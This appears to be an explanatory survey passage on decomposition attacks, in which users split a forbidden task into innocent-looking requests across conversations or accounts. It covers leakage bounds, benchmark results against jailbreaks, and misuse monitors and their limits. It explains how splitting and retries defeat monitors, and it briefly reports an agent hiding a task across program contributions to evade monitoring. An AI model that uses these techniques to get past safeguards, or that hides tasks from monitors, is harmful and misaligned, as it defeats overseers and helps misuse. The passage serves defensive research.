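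The attack on Dodd shows how important this term can be. Suppose a user knows that she earns either $15K or $16K and thinks both equally likely. He believes that the other four women together earn a whole number of thousands from $26K to $125K, with all 100 totals equally likely.

| What the user receives | Expected leakage about Dodd's salary |
|---|---|
| The women's total | 0.007 |
| The total for the other four women | 0 |
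| Both totals | 0.693 |

The women's total alone settles the question only if it is the lowest or highest possible figure, which happens one time in 100. With ε = 0.007, two questions give kε = 0.014, about a fiftieth of the real leakage. The dependence term is ln 100, or about 4.6, because someone who knew Dodd's salary could calculate the other women's total from the women's total. Adding this term more than makes up the difference. The bound is therefore correct, but it gives no protection because it allows far more leakage than the 0.693 there is to learn.

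Glukhov and colleagues point out that the term is zero if the forbidden answer determines every reply. This could happen when the permitted answers are parts of the forbidden one, such as the steps of a procedure. The leakage is then at most kε. A tracker's answers also contain padding, here the other women's salaries, which Dodd's salary does not determine. Differential privacy needs no such term, because it limits the effect of one record whatever the other records contain.

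### The cost to honest users

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a system that keeps the expected leakage from any single question within a limit, ε. It gives the model's real reply with probability *t* and otherwise returns something harmless, such as an empty reply. If L is the largest expected leakage from any one question without this system, then t = ε/L, or 1 if L is already below ε. With L = 0.7 and ε = 0.07, the system gives a real reply one time in ten. This applies to honest users too, so the model becomes a tenth as useful to them on average.

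A tracker can defeat even this system. Suppose the model already refuses direct questions about Dodd, and no other single question leaks more than 0.007. If ε = 0.007, then t = 1 and the system always answers both questions in the attack.

A more general result covers any system that meets the limit and any honest user who wants to learn something. The amount he can learn from a reply is at most ε plus two other quantities:

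- how uncertain he would still be about his own question if he knew the forbidden answer;
- how much the reply teaches an attacker about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

The result applies to every forbidden question and attacker considered, so the smallest such sum sets the limit. For a payroll clerk who needs Dodd's salary, both extra quantities are zero, and he can learn no more than ε. This limit doesn't prevent someone from studying the men's pay, because Dodd's salary gives little information about it. The conflict is therefore greatest where honest and malicious users want the same knowledge, such as a nurse and a poisoner who may both ask what dose of a drug is dangerous.

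### Do the assumptions fit real services?

The college can list the 12 salaries it wants to protect. A general-purpose service would have to list every harmful question and estimate what its users already believe about the answers. The leakage depends heavily on those beliefs. Raising a user's confidence from 90% to 99% leaks about 0.09, while raising it from 1% to 99% leaks about 4.5. The service usually can't tell which of these users is asking, and it can't calculate the largest leakage over every possible prompt.

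The measure also captures the knowledge a user gains from a model better than the labor the model saves. An expert who could write a harmful program himself may use a model only to save a month's work. His beliefs would hardly change, so the measured leakage would be small even though the model had helped him.

The random system relies on the assumption that its harmless replies reveal nothing, which is reasonable when chance alone decides whether to withhold an answer. An ordinary language model refuses because of what the user asked, so the user may learn from a refusal that he has found an important part. An audit that used the true answer to decide whether to refuse had the same weakness.

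It is realistic to assume separate conversations, since users can open as many as they like. The limit of *k* questions is harder to justify. If the system gives a real reply one time in ten, a user who can repeat his question will get one after ten attempts on average. To enforce the limit, the service would have to count his questions across conversations and accounts, which a rule that judges each prompt alone cannot do.

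## Can a service judge a series of prompts together?

If the school gave its tutoring model a record of everything each pupil has asked, the model could refuse to help word an essay when the pupil already has an outline and the evidence. To apply such a rule, a service has to link related requests and detect when their answers add up to forbidden help. Researchers have built monitors that do this fairly well within one conversation or account, but an attacker can spread his requests over accounts that the service can't connect.

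### How much splitting a task helps

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much a decomposition attack helps an attacker. To find harmful questions that a weak model could not answer and a well-guarded strong model would refuse, they narrowed 4,800 candidates to 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. A weak model without safeguards split each question into harmless-looking parts, put these to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. The researchers compared this attack with four kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules.

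| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best jailbreak | Correct when split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Of the four models tested, all now old, splitting helped most with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused nearly every direct question. On harmless questions, which the strong model answered anyway, splitting gave worse results than asking directly, so the gain came from avoiding refusals, not from working through a problem in steps. Some of the correct answers would be lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice.

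Newer models may give attackers more useful answers to combine. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, split 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions each and varied only the model that answered them. Within two families of models, the larger ones tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, yet its answers compared well with those of other models, so a partial refusal may leave an attacker with enough. Other language models judged how useful the answers were, and some of them often disagreed.

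### Reading a conversation from the start

A service can judge a series of prompts most easily when the attacker sends them all in one conversation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a "lightweight sequential monitor", a second model that estimates at each step of the conversation whether the requests so far serve a harmful goal.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the prompts from that work alongside other monitors. They used 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests to an AI agent, and let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless ones. They counted the first flag as well timed if it came after the agent had committed itself to something harmful but before it had finished the whole task.

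| What the monitor judges | Harmful series flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| All requests so far (Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt) | 94% | 14% |
| All requests so far (their prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning) | 95% | 26% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% |

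Conversation history helps a monitor find harmful series of prompts. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag may be sensible caution or a guess. Of 21 early flags examined, one came when nothing in the conversation had been harmful. Most monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent immediately refused the harmful request.

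A 10% rate of false flags would be far too high for blocking users automatically. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations were harmful, a monitor that caught 94 of them would also flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The test conversations were also artificial, since a single model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools.

Developers can use similar monitors to watch for an agent that misbehaves without its user's knowledge. According to Pramod and colleagues, Hills and colleagues found in 2026 that an agent could spread a hidden task over several contributions to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. The operator in this case can know that all the actions came from the same agent, while a service watching for misuse by its users often can't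 tell whether a series of prompts came from the same person.

### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

If an attacker starts new conversations but keeps the same account, the service can still collect his requests. Brown and colleagues first tested how well a detector could judge each request alone. Its score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe prompts, scored 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on such attacks raised the score to 0.76.

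They then tried judging users instead of single requests. One method gave the detector only a user's most recent requests. An attacker could defeat it by asking harmless questions until the revealing ones were no longer among the most recent, much as Hoffman and Miller's user might hide his queries among routine ones. A better method kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and had a model read them together. The score for a large model, Llama 3 70B, rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while the trained Llama Guard's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

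Harmless questions still weakened this defense, because some of them looked suspicious enough to enter the list. To catch attackers who asked many such questions, the monitor had to flag many more honest users. It also worked only if all of an attacker's requests came from the same account.

### Searching everyone's requests

A service can look for related requests across accounts without knowing who owns them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this on an attack in which one model planned a cybersecurity exercise and gave small tasks to stronger agents in separate accounts. The planner solved none of the exercises alone and 37% to 40% with the agents' help. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read each agent's session separately caught only about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks in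 which the attacker kept the whole task in one session.

Their defense works in three steps:

1. A monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system places the request in a group with similar earlier requests from any account.
3. If the request looks suspicious or its group has gathered enough suspicious material, another model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

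The last step is slow, but about 99% of traffic avoids any noticeable delay. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of false refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, both at a false-refusal rate of about 1.5%. A large service might have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the system refused any one of its requests, even if the attacker had already obtained other parts.

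Grouping questions by similarity can fail when the parts of a task are about different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor force and sensor calibration. They trained a small model to recognize questions that serve the same goal. For each new question, it finds the most closely related earlier ones, and a second model judges them together.

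One version flagged 74% of the harmful questions in the test when given five related questions, and 52% when given only one. With five, 91% of its flags were correct, but that figure depends on the share of test questions that were harmful, and would be much lower in traffic where few are.

Liao and colleagues also hid the test questions among 50,000 real ones from users of a chatbot. For 96% of the test questions, the top search result was another part of the same task. That share fell to 77% when they added five similar questions with different goals for each test question. In the most difficult test, the five search methods they compared matched 88% to 96% of harmless questions but only 51% to 62% of harmful ones.

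Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their system might combine an honest user's question with unrelated ones and refuse it because together they resemble a harmful plan that nobody had. They propose the system as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defense.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, report better figures for a system that uses no account information. It too learns to match requests with the same harmful goal, but uses a second measure of similarity to avoid matching honest requests that only share a topic. In their tests, it detected more than 76% of harmful goals with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. It did much worse in a later test where honest users asked for the same things as the attacker.

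### When attackers and honest users look alike

That test comes from *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which examines what even a perfect monitor could do if an attacker could open accounts that the service could not link.

In one model, a forbidden task requires several parts. The service would refuse the whole task but would answer a request for any one part, because honest users request the same parts. The attacker can't complete the task without these answers. The service has unlimited computing power, sees every request, and knows which accounts it can link. It may even know which part each request supplies, but it doesn't know who will combine the answers outside the service.

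Suppose one new account asks the tutoring model for an outline, a second asks for evidence and a third asks for advice on wording. The accounts may belong to one pupil who will combine the answers and hand in the result, or to three pupils who each need help with one part of their own essay. The requests are the same in both cases, so a rule that relies only on their text can't tell the cases apart, even with a better language model.

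If the service could link one pupil's requests, it could answer two of them and refuse the third. That would stop him without refusing anyone who needed only one part. If it can't link them, the protection it can offer depends on how many honest users want the same parts.

Imagine that one pupil is trying to assemble an essay while honest pupils make 70 requests for the same parts: 10 for the outline, 20 for the evidence and 40 for the wording. Every request comes from a new account, and the service can't tell which ones are his. It needs to withhold only one part, so it does least harm by refusing outlines. It could refuse them all or decide at random whether to do so:

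| Chance that the service refuses all outlines | Honest requests refused on average | Dishonest pupil's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 70 | 100% |
| 10% | 1 of 70 | 90% |
| 50% | 5 of 70 | 50% |
| 100% | 10 of 70 | 0% |

No rule can do better, because the dishonest pupil's request for an outline is equally likely to be any of the 11. A rule that refuses it half the time must also refuse, on average, five of the ten honest requests. Refusing requests for the evidence or the wording instead would affect a larger number of honest pupils.

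In general, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest success rate the service can guarantee against an attacker who tries once is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of honest requests it refuses. For a single task, D is the number of honest requests for the part that the fewest honest users want. For several tasks with no parts in common, it is the sum of these numbers.

Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 programming tasks, 365 parts and 11,393 honest requests for those parts. Stopping every attack would mean refusing 1,998 of the honest requests (D), or about 17.5%. If the service could refuse only 1% of the honest requests, the formula would give the attacker a success rate of about 94%.

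The service can stop attackers while refusing far fewer honest requests if those requests come from accounts it can recognize. Suppose all ten honest requests for an outline come through the school's established account. The service can refuse the first request for an outline from any new account and answer later ones from the same account. This stops the dishonest pupil and refuses one honest request instead of ten. In the researchers' test, this approach stopped every attacker who tried only once, while refusing about 0.8% of the honest requests.

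Sun and colleagues' result applies only to tasks in which every part has an honest use, because a service can refuse any part that has none.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

Recognizable accounts offer less protection against someone who can repeat a refused request. In the same test, when the service could refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker's success rate rose from zero to 37% with two attempts at each part and to 92% with sixteen. Honest users also try again, so a service that keeps refusing the attacker has to keep refusing honest users too, and it soon reaches the limit. If the limit instead applied to the share of honest users who never got an answer, the number of attempts would not affect the tradeoff.

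Retries weaken a monitor even more when its decisions vary. If it independently refuses each of the dishonest pupil's requests 90% of the time, he has a 0.1% chance of getting all three parts with one try at each and a 98% chance with 50 tries at each.

An attacker can also learn from refusals which kinds of request get through, but the service doesn't learn whether it refused an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker who learned this way typically succeeded about 99% of the time, compared with 47% for one who kept to a fixed approach.

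Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defense and one given the exact part each request supplied. They capped refusals at 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, 97.6% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt against the best policy within these limits. TwinGate and an adapted version of the monitor that groups similar requests stopped no attacks.

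Other tests used types of tasks that were new to the defenses. When there were many honest requests for the parts, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. When there was only one honest request for each of the attacker's, one policy reduced the success rate to 40% on the first attempt, but the rate rose to 84% by the fifth.

These experiments may make existing monitors look worse than they are. Several of the adapted versions used the same small language model as their judge, and a larger one might recognize dangerous combinations better. The honest requests were artificial, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many real users ask for the same parts as attackers. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the judge, but it assumes that the service can't tell the attacker's requests from honest ones.

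### Why a service can't audit text exactly

A database audit can calculate everything that follows from a user's answers because each answer is a linear equation. In Sun and colleagues' model, the service does the equivalent by keeping a ledger of the parts a user has received. A task becomes possible once the user has every part it requires, so the service refuses the request that would complete the set.

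Whose answers go into the ledger matters as much as it does in a database. The researchers tried three arrangements, all with exact knowledge of what each request supplied:

| Whose answers share a ledger | Attacks that succeed | Honest requests for the same parts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0% | 22% |
| Those from accounts the service can link | 100% | 0% |
| Those that one person really combines | 0% | 0% |

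The first two arrangements have the same strengths and weaknesses as an audit with one shared matrix or a separate matrix for each user. The last requires information the service doesn't have.

Even the ledger is exact only because the researchers wrote a fixed list of parts for each task and a computer test for each part. An essay has no such list, and one answer might supply only half of what the pupil needs, so the service has to use judgment.

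Judging requests together is unreliable even for small sets. Sun and colleagues asked a language model whether the requests in each of 120 cases would complete a task. It rated a set that would complete the task higher than one that would not about 76% of the time. To catch every completing set, it would have had to wrongly flag 48% of the others.

### Finding out who is asking

According to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, developers' standard monitors read one conversation or agent session at a time. Developers can also examine several sessions together. In 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations. A separate program had divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic later recognized the operation by combining evidence from different sessions. Such an investigation can use more information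 than a monitor that must decide before each reply, but it may come too late to prevent the harm.

Closing the accounts involved stops an attacker only if he can't easily replace them. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend getting better evidence of who is asking or making new identities harder to obtain. A service could require payment, limit the number of requests or give users credentials that protect their privacy. It could also offer sensitive help only to users it has vetted. Honest requests would then come from recognizable accounts, and an attacker would have to pass the vetting several times to split a task across accounts. But people who couldn't prove who they were, or didn't want to, would lose access to that help.

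Searching everyone's requests avoids identity checks but creates another privacy problem, because the service has to store and compare private conversations. Liao and colleagues say a service would have to settle questions including consent, how long to keep the records and who controls access to them. Some chatbots already keep past conversations to remember a user's preferences, but the user may not have agreed to have those records used to judge strangers' requests. Deleting the records sooner would protect privacy but let an attacker avoid detection by waiting between requests.

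A low false-positive rate can still mean many wrongful refusals. At a rate of 0.2%, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would refuse 20,000 of them. These refusals may fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as security researchers. If one harmless request in a thousand asks for something that attackers also need for part of an attack, a service could refuse every such request and still have an overall false-refusal rate of only 0.1%.
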